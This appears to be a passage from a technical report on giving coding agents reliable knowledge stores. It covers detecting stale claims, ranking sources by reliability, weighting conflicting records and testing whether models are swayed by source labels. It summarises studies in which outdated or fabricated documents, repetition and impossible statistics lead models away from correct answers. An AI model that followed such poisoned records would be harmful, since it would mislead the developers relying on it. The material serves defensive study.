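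### EA-Graph

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that detects when earlier checks no longer apply. When an agent verifies a claim about a program, the memory stores a hash of the values and logic that the claim depends on. If a later hash differs, the claim is stale.

EA-Graph grades evidence and freshness separately. Evidence can be "proven", "partial" or "unknown", while freshness is either "fresh" or "stale". A claim can be both proven and stale, which means the check was sound but the thing it covered has since changed. If any premise of an answer is stale, the system withholds the answer, however strong the evidence was, and reports what has changed.

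Sometimes an agent cannot settle a claim even after rechecking it. Suppose a program stores a standard rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80 in one table. An update leaves the standard rate unchanged and shows that the VIP rate has changed, but doesn't include the new number. The claim about the standard rate still holds, but the claim about the VIP rate becomes "unprovable" because the agent has no new value to check it against. The agent can keep 0.80 in the program for now, but it should no longer report it as verified.

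To test the memory, Hsu and colleagues generated seven artificial codebases, each with 96 behaviors that an earlier session had verified. In each, the agent maintained a translation of a reference program. The agent then received a new version of the reference with about 18 changed values, one change in logic and three missing definitions. It could read the new version but not run it or see the old one, and it had to classify each earlier claim as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

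Checking whole files for changes would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviors, but only about 17 depended on something that had changed, so about four in five warnings would have been false. The same can happen with database records. If an operator hashes an entire advisory, adding a link will make its review look out of date, so it is better to hash each field separately, including the affected versions and the severity score.

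The researchers tested the agents on each codebase with EA-Graph's hashed claims, with prose notes listing what the earlier session had checked, and with no notes. They scored the agents with F1, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that should have been flagged with the share of claims needing a flag that the agent flagged. These are the median scores for the two models, both made by Anthropic.

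| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller) | Claude Sonnet 5 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed claims | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| No notes | 0.286 | 1.000 |

Haiku did better with hashed claims than with either alternative in all seven codebases. Sonnet always scored perfectly with hashed claims, but it often did so without them, and the differences were not statistically significant. Without hashes, Sonnet usually reconstructed the old values from the translated program, which still contained them. Prose notes hardly helped either model, because they recorded that someone had checked a behavior but not the values they had seen.

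A correct list of stale claims did not guarantee good decisions. In one session, EA-Graph gave Haiku the right list, but Haiku rejected most of it while reasoning and reported only 22% of the claims it should have flagged. In another session, Haiku classified every claim correctly and then broke the whole program while trying to update it.

The generated codebases gave the researchers known answers that no model could have memorized, but they were unusually tidy. Most changes were to plain values that a program can easily extract, and the software could trace exactly what each behavior depended on. In a real database, someone might forget to list a dependency, and the software would then not flag a change to it. The researchers ran each combination of model, memory and codebase only once, and they did not test the "partial" and "unknown" grades or answers that depend on a chain of claims.

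EA-Graph may be unnecessary where a complete history is available. In an early round of the experiment, 19 of 24 sessions simply compared the new reference with the previous version, and all three kinds of memory performed about equally well. The researchers removed the history for later rounds. An operator whose source publishes a reliable change log should probably start with that log.

### Whether models heed dates

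An agent may have the right dates and still rely on outdated information. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. They gave models outdated documents about questions the models had answered correctly without help. With no instruction to trust the document, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37% of its correct medical answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30%. These figures rose to 75% and 66% when the models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. The larger GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document per question.

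The researchers then tested whether dates help. For 50 of the cases, they changed only the date on which the model was supposed to answer. The old document still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the models switched in 47 to 50 cases. Smaller models improved much less.

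Unsurprisingly, the models needed more than a publication date, which doesn't show when advice expired. This result is a strong reason to store an explicit end date, or a link to the replacement record, whenever the source provides one. With "replaced in March 2024", a model can simply compare dates instead of guessing from "published in 2019" whether the advice still applies.

Oh and colleagues found that import dates can mislead models about which version of a record to use, even when each version has a revision date. They gave five open-weight models two versions of a Wikipedia article, with revision dates, and asked about a day when the newer version was the latest available. Each version also had an import date, which should not have affected the answer. The newer version's import date matched the day in the question, and the older version's was a day later. Swapping the import dates,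 with the text and revision dates unchanged, lowered the models' accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points on 595 articles. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models mostly switched to the older version's answer.

Telling the models not to choose by import date did not fix this. Accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 articles. Swapping import dates that were months away from the date in the question had little effect, so the large losses are specific to import dates close to the time the user asks about. Such dates are common in practice, because users often ask about the present and databases often import records shortly beforehand.

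The strongest models in the study largely avoided the error. The swap changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the same 128 articles by no more than 2.3 points. On invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at low reasoning effort, but nearly all its responses still included the correct answer, and many lost credit only for adding other text. The error is therefore less of a concern for an operator using a current frontier model than for one who sends routine lookups to a small, cheap model.

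For a small model, the safest approach is to keep import dates out of the text it reads and let software choose the right version. Oh and colleagues asked the five open models about the earlier date. The models scored 15.0 to 30.9 points higher when a program selected the latest version available by that date than when they saw both versions without import dates. The program can also make mistakes, because a later version may correct an error in an earlier one, so it should keep such corrections even when they postdate the period in the question.

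### Refusing or warning

A database tool can refuse to use a stale record or return it with a warning. Hsu and colleagues favor refusal, because an agent may read a warning and use the record anyway. Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence of this. In separate trials, their models sometimes labeled a document as superseded or uncertain but still followed it when answering. However, the labels were not very accurate, and Llama marked 39 of 87 current documents as superseded. Neither study directly compared refusals with warnings.

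Refusing to return stale records also withholds many correct ones when the tool cannot detect staleness precisely. At the 2% monthly rate, refusing every record once it is a year old would withhold more than three correct records for each wrong one. In EA-Graph's codebases, refusing claims based on whole-file checks would have blocked about 71 that were still sound. In a vulnerability database, a refusal can also be dangerous if the agent receives an empty result and reports that no flaw exists.

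A reasonable rule is to warn when a record is merely old and to refuse a particular conclusion when something it depends on has changed. The tool should refuse the conclusion but still return the record, along with whatever it continues to support. If a developer asks whether quillparse 2.4.1 is safe, the result could look like this:

```
question: Is version 2.4.1 safe?
answer: cannot confirm
reason: QUILL-1 was last checked before 2.4.1 existed
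last_checked: 2025-03-11
changed_since: version 2.4.1 released in September 2025
still_supported: versions before 2.4.0 are vulnerable
conflicts_with: QUILL-2
next_step: run the QUILL-2 script against 2.4.1
           in an isolated environment
```

With this result, the agent cannot cite the old review as proof that 2.4.1 is safe, but it still sees the warning about earlier versions and can run the script to find out whether 2.4.1 is safe. If the agent cannot run the script, it should report that the safety of 2.4.1 is unknown.

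## Ranking and combining records by source reliability

A search for quillparse may return more records than an agent can usefully read, and some may contradict each other even if none is stale. The database tool has to rank the records, and either the tool or the agent has to resolve any contradictions. Search engines dealt with much of this problem long before language models used them.

### Links from hand-checked sites

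PageRank, Google's original ranking method, treats links as recommendations. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Spammers exploited this by creating many bogus pages that linked to the page they wanted to promote.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed starting from a small "seed set" of sites that a person had checked. They assumed that good sites rarely link to spam. Each seed starts with the same amount of trust and divides it among the sites it links to, which pass it on in the same way:

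trust = 0.85 × trust received through links + 0.15 × starting trust

Sites outside the seed set start with no trust, and the trust they receive fades with distance from the seeds. Suppose two seeds each have a trust of 1, and one links to two sites while the other links to three. A site with links from both receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, which the factor of 0.85 reduces to about 0.71.

The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites. One researcher examined 1,250 candidates and accepted 178 as seeds, choosing only sites run by an identifiable organization, such as a university or company. The team divided all the sites into 20 groups by score and checked a sample from each. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, while nearly 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam.

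TrustRank can't rate a site that no other site links to. More than a third of the sites in the test had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether they were good or bad. Spammers can also get links from good sites by posting on their message boards or by building a "honey pot", a set of useful pages with hidden links to spam.

Wu, Goel and Davison showed in *Topical TrustRank* that topics with more seeds receive more trust, so a spam page that gets a link from one sports site by deception could outrank a good page about image processing. Their best method, which calculated trust separately for each topic, reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with TrustRank.

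Links would be a poor way to rank new vulnerability reports. The imported quillparse advisory is less than two weeks old, so few pages would link to it even if it were correct.

### Agreement with known facts

A site's popularity doesn't always match its accuracy, so *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) ignored links and estimated how often each site's facts were correct. Software at Google extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages. The method started with an accuracy of 80% for every site and used this to estimate which facts were true. It then recalculated each site's accuracy from those estimates and repeated both steps.

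The program also had to separate a site's mistakes from those of the extraction software. In the researchers' example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying accuracy read the pages and produce 12 extractions for each country, so a simple count would be a tie. But five of the "Kenya" results are extraction errors, four of them from the two least accurate programs. The method estimates the reliability of each extraction program as well as each page, so it can give those programs' results less weight. A database operator faces the same problem when an importer garbles a correct record, because a simple accuracy score would count the error against the source.

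The resulting scores had almost no relationship to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5.

Most of the other sites failed the manual check because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, can score well by correctly listing every film's language as Hindi. Others failed because their facts were unrelated to the site's main topic or contained extraction errors. A site can also earn a high score by copying a reliable one. Dong and colleagues assumed that sources were independent because detecting copies among billions of pages was still unsolved.

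An operator could use curated entries to estimate the accuracy of an import feed. If the feed and the curated entries both list affected versions for 200 flaws and agree on 180, the feed's estimated accuracy is 90%. This estimate could be too high, because the flaws curators have reviewed tend to be in better-documented packages. A feed that copies the curated entries would score 100% without providing any new evidence.

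### What Google discloses about ranking today

Google's guide to its ranking systems confirms that PageRank is still part of its core ranking, though it has changed a lot. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a court exhibit, describes PageRank as a signal related to "distance from a known good source", which is close to the idea behind TrustRank. According to the call notes, PageRank feeds into a quality score that depends mostly on the site and changes little between queries.

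A mostly fixed score like this would not suit the reviewed quillparse advisory, because the advisory's usefulness depends on which version the query is about. Google partly addresses this problem by combining its quality score with separate signals of how well a page matches the query.

Google also employs human raters. In a typical test, according to Google, a rater compares results from the current search engine with those from a proposed version and judges how helpful the pages are. The ratings do not directly change a page's position, but they can affect it indirectly. According to a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Google trains a family of ranking models called RankEmbed on search logs and raters' scores. Raters can review only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of pages in Google's index. They may also give a high rating to a clear, well-organized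 page that has the wrong version number.

Freshness signals favor recent pages, but only for some queries. Someone who searches for "earthquake" just after one has happened probably wants news, while at other times advice on preparation may be more useful. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* explains that freshness matters more in searches about current news than in searches for dictionary definitions. Freshness signals don't measure whether a page is correct, and the fabricated SQLite reports were also new.

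Google has several other rules that a database tool could adopt. It removes near-duplicate results, usually shows no more than two pages from one site, and tries to rank original reporting above pages that cite it. When it has little confidence in the results overall, it can display a notice saying so. A database tool could likewise tell an agent that it found only weak records, so the agent doesn't assume the first result is good.

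### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

Most RAG systems rank documents only by similarity, a score for how closely a document's meaning matches the query. A simple way to include reliability is to multiply this score by a *source prior*, a number set in advance for each type of source:

score = similarity × source prior

Suppose an imported record has a similarity of 0.80 and a prior of 0.6, while a curated record has a similarity of 0.60 and a prior of 1.0.

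- Imported record: 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Curated record: 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.60

The reviewed record ranks first even though the imported one matches the query more closely. That could be a mistake for quillparse, because the imported record's higher similarity reflects a real difference in coverage: only it mentions version 2.4.1. If the tool returned only the top result, the agent would miss the conflict between the two records.

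Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the rule on 120 health documents. They set the priors by judgment, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten queries, the system found the 15 most similar documents, multiplied their scores by the priors and returned the top five. The average share of relevant documents in the top five, or precision at five, rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

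The researchers defined relevance by topic, regardless of source. A rule based on source type alone can improve topical relevance only if the relevant documents tend to come from highly rated sources. This was evidently true of their collection, but it may not be true of a vulnerability database, where the only record of a new flaw is often unreviewed.

The rule did much less to keep out false information. The collection included ten documents with misleading medical claims, all labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. Across the ten queries, these documents took 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) without the priors and 14 (28%) with them. For two queries, the number of misleading documents in the top five rose when the priors were used.

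Even this small improvement depended on labels that correctly identified the bad sources. When the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of more reliable sources, the priors were less effective at keeping them out. An operator should therefore assign the source type from the import path, never from a field the submitter can fill in.

How much the priors differ also matters. In a test on four of the queries, priors that differed by at most 0.25 raised precision at five from 0.50 to only 0.55, while the original priors raised it to 0.80. Even larger differences brought no further improvement. With so few queries, these results are too uncertain to guide the choice of priors in another database.

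### Estimating reliability by comparing sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a system called RA-RAG that estimates reliability from the sources' answers instead of relying on preset numbers. It works as follows:

1. The system asks a language model the same question once for each source, giving it only documents from that source.
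2. If the documents do not support the model's answer, the system changes the answer to "I don't know".
3. It groups answers that have the same meaning and takes a vote, with equal weights at first.
4. After many questions, it calculates how often each source agreed with the winning answer, leaving out the "I don't know" responses.
5. It gives the sources that agreed more often a larger weight and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

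In one example, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two sources give November 2018, and one gives the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote picks the wrong year. RA-RAG chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the source giving that date at 0.89, and that of the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

The method doesn't require anyone to check the answers by hand, but it depends on sources making different mistakes. If most of them copied the same error, that error would win the first vote, and the system would then lower the weight of any source that was correct. Adding curated answers for some of the questions would help prevent this.

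Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mostly on sources they had constructed from true and false documents. In one test, each of nine sources was either 90% or 10% accurate. RA-RAG still worked well when more than four were unreliable, while simple majority voting became much worse.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against news articles. The estimates were fairly close to the share of claims that fact-checking had found true: 17.5% against 16.5% for one politician, 53.9% against 60.6% for the other, and 66.0% against 73.8% for the account. The account was harder to assess because it posted breaking news, which other sources had not yet covered as fully. They expect similar difficulty with specialized topics. A flaw in a little-used package would be such a topic. They also warn that a reliable source can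 suddenly start publishing false information, for example if someone hacks its account.

Some later work has gone back to preset scores. Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, combine relevance and credibility by addition:

score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility

The system gives each web domain a credibility score between 0.4 and 1.0 according to its type. Wikipedia is in the top category, although its own rules do not treat its articles as reliable sources. The system uses the selected text to decide whether a claim is checkable, not whether it is true. On a set of tweets, it had the same F1 score, 0.857, as a version that used the search engine's default order. On political debates, the two versions scored 0.695 and 0.691, respectively.

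Addition can also favor documents that have little to do with the question. With these weights, a highly credible document with a relevance of 0.10 scores 0.46, while a document with a relevance of 0.45 and the lowest credibility scores 0.43. Multiplication would rank the second document higher, at 0.18 against 0.10. Multiplication is probably safer for a database with a small curated tier, because few curated records will be relevant to any one question.

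### Weighing votes by accuracy

Ranking determines which records the agent sees, but the agent may still need to combine records that disagree. If a source is right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, its vote should have a weight equal to its log-odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a curated source is right 95% of the time and an import is right 70% of the time. The curated source gets a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and the import gets ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because its answer is no better than a coin flip.

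The next table shows what happens when one curated record gives one answer and several independent imports give the other.

| Imports that disagree | Combined weight of imports | Chance that the curated record is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 78% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 60% |
| 4 | 3.39 | 39% |

Four imports narrowly outweigh the curated record, so the agent should report a serious conflict and not treat the imports' answer as established.

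For a question with two possible answers, RA-RAG's formula would instead give a weight of 2*p* − 1, or 0.90 for the curated source and 0.40 for an import. Three imports would then outweigh the curated record, 1.20 to 0.90, even though the curated record still has a 60% chance of being right. Log-odds weights avoid this error if the accuracy figures are correct.

The accuracy figures are the weakest part of the calculation. The 95% and 70% used here are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the accuracy of reviewed and unreviewed advisories. A source's accuracy also varies by question. For example, the reviewed quillparse advisory might need a weight of 2.94 for a question about version 2.3 but close to 0 for one about version 2.4.1.

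Small samples can produce extreme weights. If a feed was right in all three of its checked records, its measured accuracy is 100% and the formula gives it an infinite weight. A common correction adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer. The estimate becomes 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the weight becomes 1.39.

The calculation also assumes that both answers were equally likely before anyone looked at the records. The right starting point is how often fixes are incomplete, whether or not anyone reports them. If that rate is 20%, the operator adds ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39 to the imports' side. Four imports that report an incomplete fix would then total 2.00, which is less than the curated record's weight. The share of reports that are correct, such as one in five after obvious duplicates are removed, would be the wrong starting point. It already reflects how reliable the reports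 are, so combining it with the imports' weights would count the same evidence twice.

Another assumption, that each source is equally accurate when it reports a flaw and when it reports that software is safe, is false for many sources. A feed that publishes every submission will rarely miss a reported flaw but will raise many false alarms, so an operator should measure the two kinds of error separately. A source with no record about a package should usually get no vote on it.

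Sources need larger weights when a question has many possible answers, because two sources are then unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Dong and colleagues' model spreads a source's errors evenly over *n* wrong answers, which makes the weight ln(*np* / (1 − *p*)). With ten possible wrong answers, the curated source's weight is 5.25 and an import's is 3.15, so two agreeing imports outweigh the curated record. In practice, errors are not spread evenly. If an advisory's wording makes it easy to misread the affected versions in a particular way, several importers may make the same mistake independently, and this formula would give them too much weight.

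### Counting copies once

All these calculations are valid only if the sources make their errors independently. If four databases copied the same feed, they provide one piece of evidence with a weight of 0.85, not four with a total weight of 3.39. The chance that the curated record is right is then 89% instead of 39%.

The tool should use the original source and import path fields to group records by original source before it counts votes. For the imported quillparse advisory, the CVE record, the NVD's copy and GitHub's copy count as one report. The tool should do this grouping itself rather than leave it to the language model, which may be more likely to accept a claim it reads several times.

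Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose each of the last three imports has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise checks the claim itself. If the claim is true, the chance that all four support it is

0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7)³ ≈ 0.430

If the claim is false, the chance is

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)³ ≈ 0.082

The combined weight is the logarithm of the ratio between these chances, about 1.65. The four imports carry about as much weight as two independent ones, and the curated record outweighs them.

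Missing provenance makes copies harder to identify. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct facts, because accurate sources will agree anyway. If two records have the same misspelled function name or the same impossible line number, one is probably a copy of the other. When an operator cannot tell whether imports are independent, counting them as one is more cautious when deciding whether to overrule a curated record. It may be the wrong choice when deciding whether to investigate, since even one credible report can justify a test.

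Sources can share errors without copying each other. Two importers that use the same language model to extract facts may misread a document in the same way. A curator's review that is based on an imported report is also not a fully independent check of that report.

### Filter, weight or fall back

An operator can handle a less reliable tier in three ways. *Filtering* removes it from the search. *Weighting* includes it but gives its records less influence. *Falling back* means searching it only when the curated tier has no answer.

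Hwang and colleagues tested three versions of RA-RAG that roughly match these choices. The table shows how accurately GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, answered general-knowledge questions.

| Method | 10 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: ask only the four most reliable sources | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| Fall back: go down the list until four sources have an answer | 72.7% | 76.8% |
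| Weight: ask every source and weight the votes | 74.4% | 78.0% |

Filtering did worst because the most reliable sources often had nothing about the question. Weighting was slightly more accurate than falling back, but with 1,000 sources it cost more than 100 times as much because it needed 1,000 model calls per question, while falling back needed fewer than nine on average. The fallback version still combined up to four answers, so it was less strict than a system that stops at the first curated answer. The sources were also artificial, and each covered about 60% of the questions, which may be much more than a curated tier covers.

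Whether to filter out imported records or fall back on them depends on more than accuracy, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose a curated tier covers 60% of questions and is right 95% of the time, and imports cover the rest and are right 70% of the time. Filtering gives correct answers to 57% of all questions, wrong answers to 3% and no answer to 40%. Falling back raises correct answers to 85% and wrong answers to 15%. The extra answers would be useful to a developer who wants leads to investigate, but a poor basis for a program that rewrites code automatically.

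With the weights used earlier, weighting and falling back choose the same answer unless at least four independent imports contradict the curated record. Weighting also uses the imports to adjust the agent's confidence. One import that agrees with the curated record raises the chance that it is right from 95% to 98%, and one that disagrees lowers it to 89%. A system that falls back on imports only when the curated tier is empty would make neither adjustment.

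This is a serious problem for quillparse because the curated tier returns a record, so a simple fallback rule would stop there and miss the report about version 2.4.1. A better rule is to search the imports whenever no curated record covers the exact version, date or product in the question. For version 2.3, the tool could stop at the reviewed advisory. For version 2.4.1, it would also search the imports and return both records, with the conflict marked.

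## Testing whether a model uses source labels

When a tool returns conflicting records, an agent's answer depends partly on how the model treats their *source labels*, the text or fields that give a record's source, tier or reliability. To test whether the model uses these labels, a developer has to change them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Reading the answers isn't enough, because a model can reach the right answer while ignoring the labels.

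### Which sources models favor

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from four families. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or organization. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one. The model could not rely on its training because the facts were invented.

The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added a source to each table. For example, suppose a model gives one of two birth dates a 50% probability without sources. If that rises to 70% when the date comes from a government agency and the other comes from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Many models tend to favor a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

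All 13 models favored a value with a source over one without. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An operator's trust tiers are therefore added to preferences the model already has. A model might favor quillparse's maintainer over an outside researcher before it reads either advisory's review status.

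These preferences can depend on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different sources, and asked which was better. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% for papers on computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal has no special expertise in computer vision.

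Other differences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was shown the organization's name, but only 53% when it was shown its X handle. An operator should therefore use the same wording for a source or tier everywhere, and test the exact wording the agent will receive.

Khan and colleagues also gave models real news articles about 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Switching the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any source did little and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Specific instructions worked better in a separate shopping test. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

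### Stated and actual preferences

Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable substitute for testing its choices. Khan and colleagues compared models' direct answers about sources with their choices between items from those sources. The two agreed well for the h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers, with models consistently favoring higher values.

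For other credentials, a model's stated preferences could conflict with its choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini tended to favor news sources with fewer followers on X, but it favored those with more followers when choosing articles. Models also treated "established in" a certain year differently from the equivalent age in years.

Schuster and colleagues made a similar comparison for 15 pairs of source types in each of 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behavior but stronger. In 38, there was a significant stated preference for one type of source, but the model's behavior significantly favored the other. A model may therefore not favor reviewed advisories when it has to choose, even if its stated preference is for them.

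### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a competing value from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media value appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points |

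All 13 models favored the social media value when it appeared in two tables, even when both tables came from the same user. When it appeared in one table that named two users, they still favored the government agency's value. Repeating the text had much more effect than adding a second user, although only a second user could provide new evidence.

Telling models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training reduced the effect much further in the one model the researchers trained. These results are another reason for the database tool to merge copies before the model sees them.

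Repetition affects newer models in different ways. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented disputes and distinguished the effect of repeated reports from that of independent ones. Repeating a report changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 2.7 percentage points, but its choices changed by 75.0 points when two speakers reported separate observations instead of the same one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 17.3 and 27.0 points, so it distinguished copies from new evidence less sharply. Repetition shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23.0 points in the opposite direction.

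The order of the reports can also affect a model's choices. Changing which report came first shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. A developer who switches models therefore has to repeat the tests.

### Impossible statistics

A record can also look reliable because it contains precise figures. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models noticed when such figures were impossible. In one case, an analyst estimated that a company keeps 75% of its customers and gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. For a sample that size, the interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

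When the models reviewed this kind of claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Other errors were harder for them to identify. In a marketing example, the reported p-value was lower than the statistical test could produce, and no model identified this error more than 23% of the time.

The researchers then put the claims into a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates, and asked the model for its own estimate. They measured a source's influence as

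influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means that it matched the source being tested. In one chat, the analyst's estimate was 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the analyst's interval as suspiciously narrow but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint, 53.5%, gives an influence of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

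Across the six models and three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley could read the reasoning of five models. In the customer example, these models questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the source in about half to three-quarters of those cases.

The researchers also tried three prompts. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. A request to verify the statistics reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but in five of them it reduced the influence of valid statistics by about as much. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.19 for impossible statistics and 0.15 for valid ones. The third prompt listed the exact errors to look for, which a developer would rarely know in advance. Its results were mixed, and it made two models rely more on both kinds of statistics.

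Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce general rather than selective doubt. This is mostly right, but there were exceptions. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to verify statistics reduced the influence of impossible figures by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. Giving GPT-5.4 the list of errors reduced the influence of impossible figures by 0.22 and that of valid ones by 0.04.

The fabricated SQLite reports contained similar false precision, such as nonexistent line numbers. An agent could check each record separately before combining them, since the models were better at finding errors in isolation. But the models also criticized every valid claim in that test, so the agent should act only on a specific error it can confirm. A simple program can count the lines in a file more reliably than either kind of prompt.

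### How a label swap works

A *label swap* changes only the source labels and keeps the evidence text fixed. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, built a test of this kind called TRUSTSWAP. It works as follows:

1. The test gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence. Each has a text, a web domain and a trust label of high, medium, low or unknown.
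2. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. It also gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and reports whether it needs more evidence.
3. The test changes every "high" label to "low" and every "low" label to "high". The other labels, the texts and the domains stay the same.
4. The model answers again, and the test compares the verdict, the confidence and the request for more evidence separately.
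5. The test counts changed verdicts only where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. The share of these verdicts that change is the *flip rate*.
6. It divides the flips into *reversals*, which are changes between "supports" and "refutes", and *abstentions*, which are changes to or from "not enough information".

Two other versions lower the labels by one step or replace them all with "unknown".

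Su and colleagues call the behavior they want a "contract". The text of the evidence should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only how confident the model is and whether it looks for more evidence. If the swap lowers the trust labels, the model should become less confident and ask for more evidence but keep its verdict.

The test used 1,584 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The five models were two sizes of Qwen3, each before and after further training in fact-checking, and Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. All five are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the models in current coding agents.

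Confidence changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more evidence. The one exception, for Veri-R1, involved only ten pairs of answers. The models therefore used the labels as signs of reliability.

Across all the datasets and prompts, the swap also changed 3.8% to 22.6% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models and 15.8% to 50.0% in Veri-R1. The next table shows the results for the largest dataset, with a neutral prompt and with one that stated the contract.

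| Model | Flip rate, neutral prompt | Reversals, neutral prompt | Flip rate, contract stated | Reversals, contract stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | 20.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |

Most flips were abstentions. In one case, two texts from the website of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. With "high" labels, the trained 4B model returned "supports" with a confidence of 0.95. With "low" labels, it returned "not enough information", with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.5, and a request for more evidence.

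Reversals were less common but more serious. One involved another claim, that mourners had not practiced social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. When the label on a Facebook post changed from "low" to "high", the same model changed its verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. The correct verdict was "refutes", so the label change corrected a mistake, which shows why a flip rate measures a model's sensitivity to labels rather than how often it is wrong.

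Stating the contract in the prompt raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting is not enough. But their prompt also told the model to request a search "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only low-trust sources supported or refuted the claim. A model that followed this instruction would abstain more often after the swap, and each abstention would count as a flip. Among the Qwen3 models, reversals fell in 8 of 12 comparisons. The result is a good reason to avoid contradictory instructions, but it is weaker evidence that a clear rule would fail.

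### Should a label ever change the verdict?

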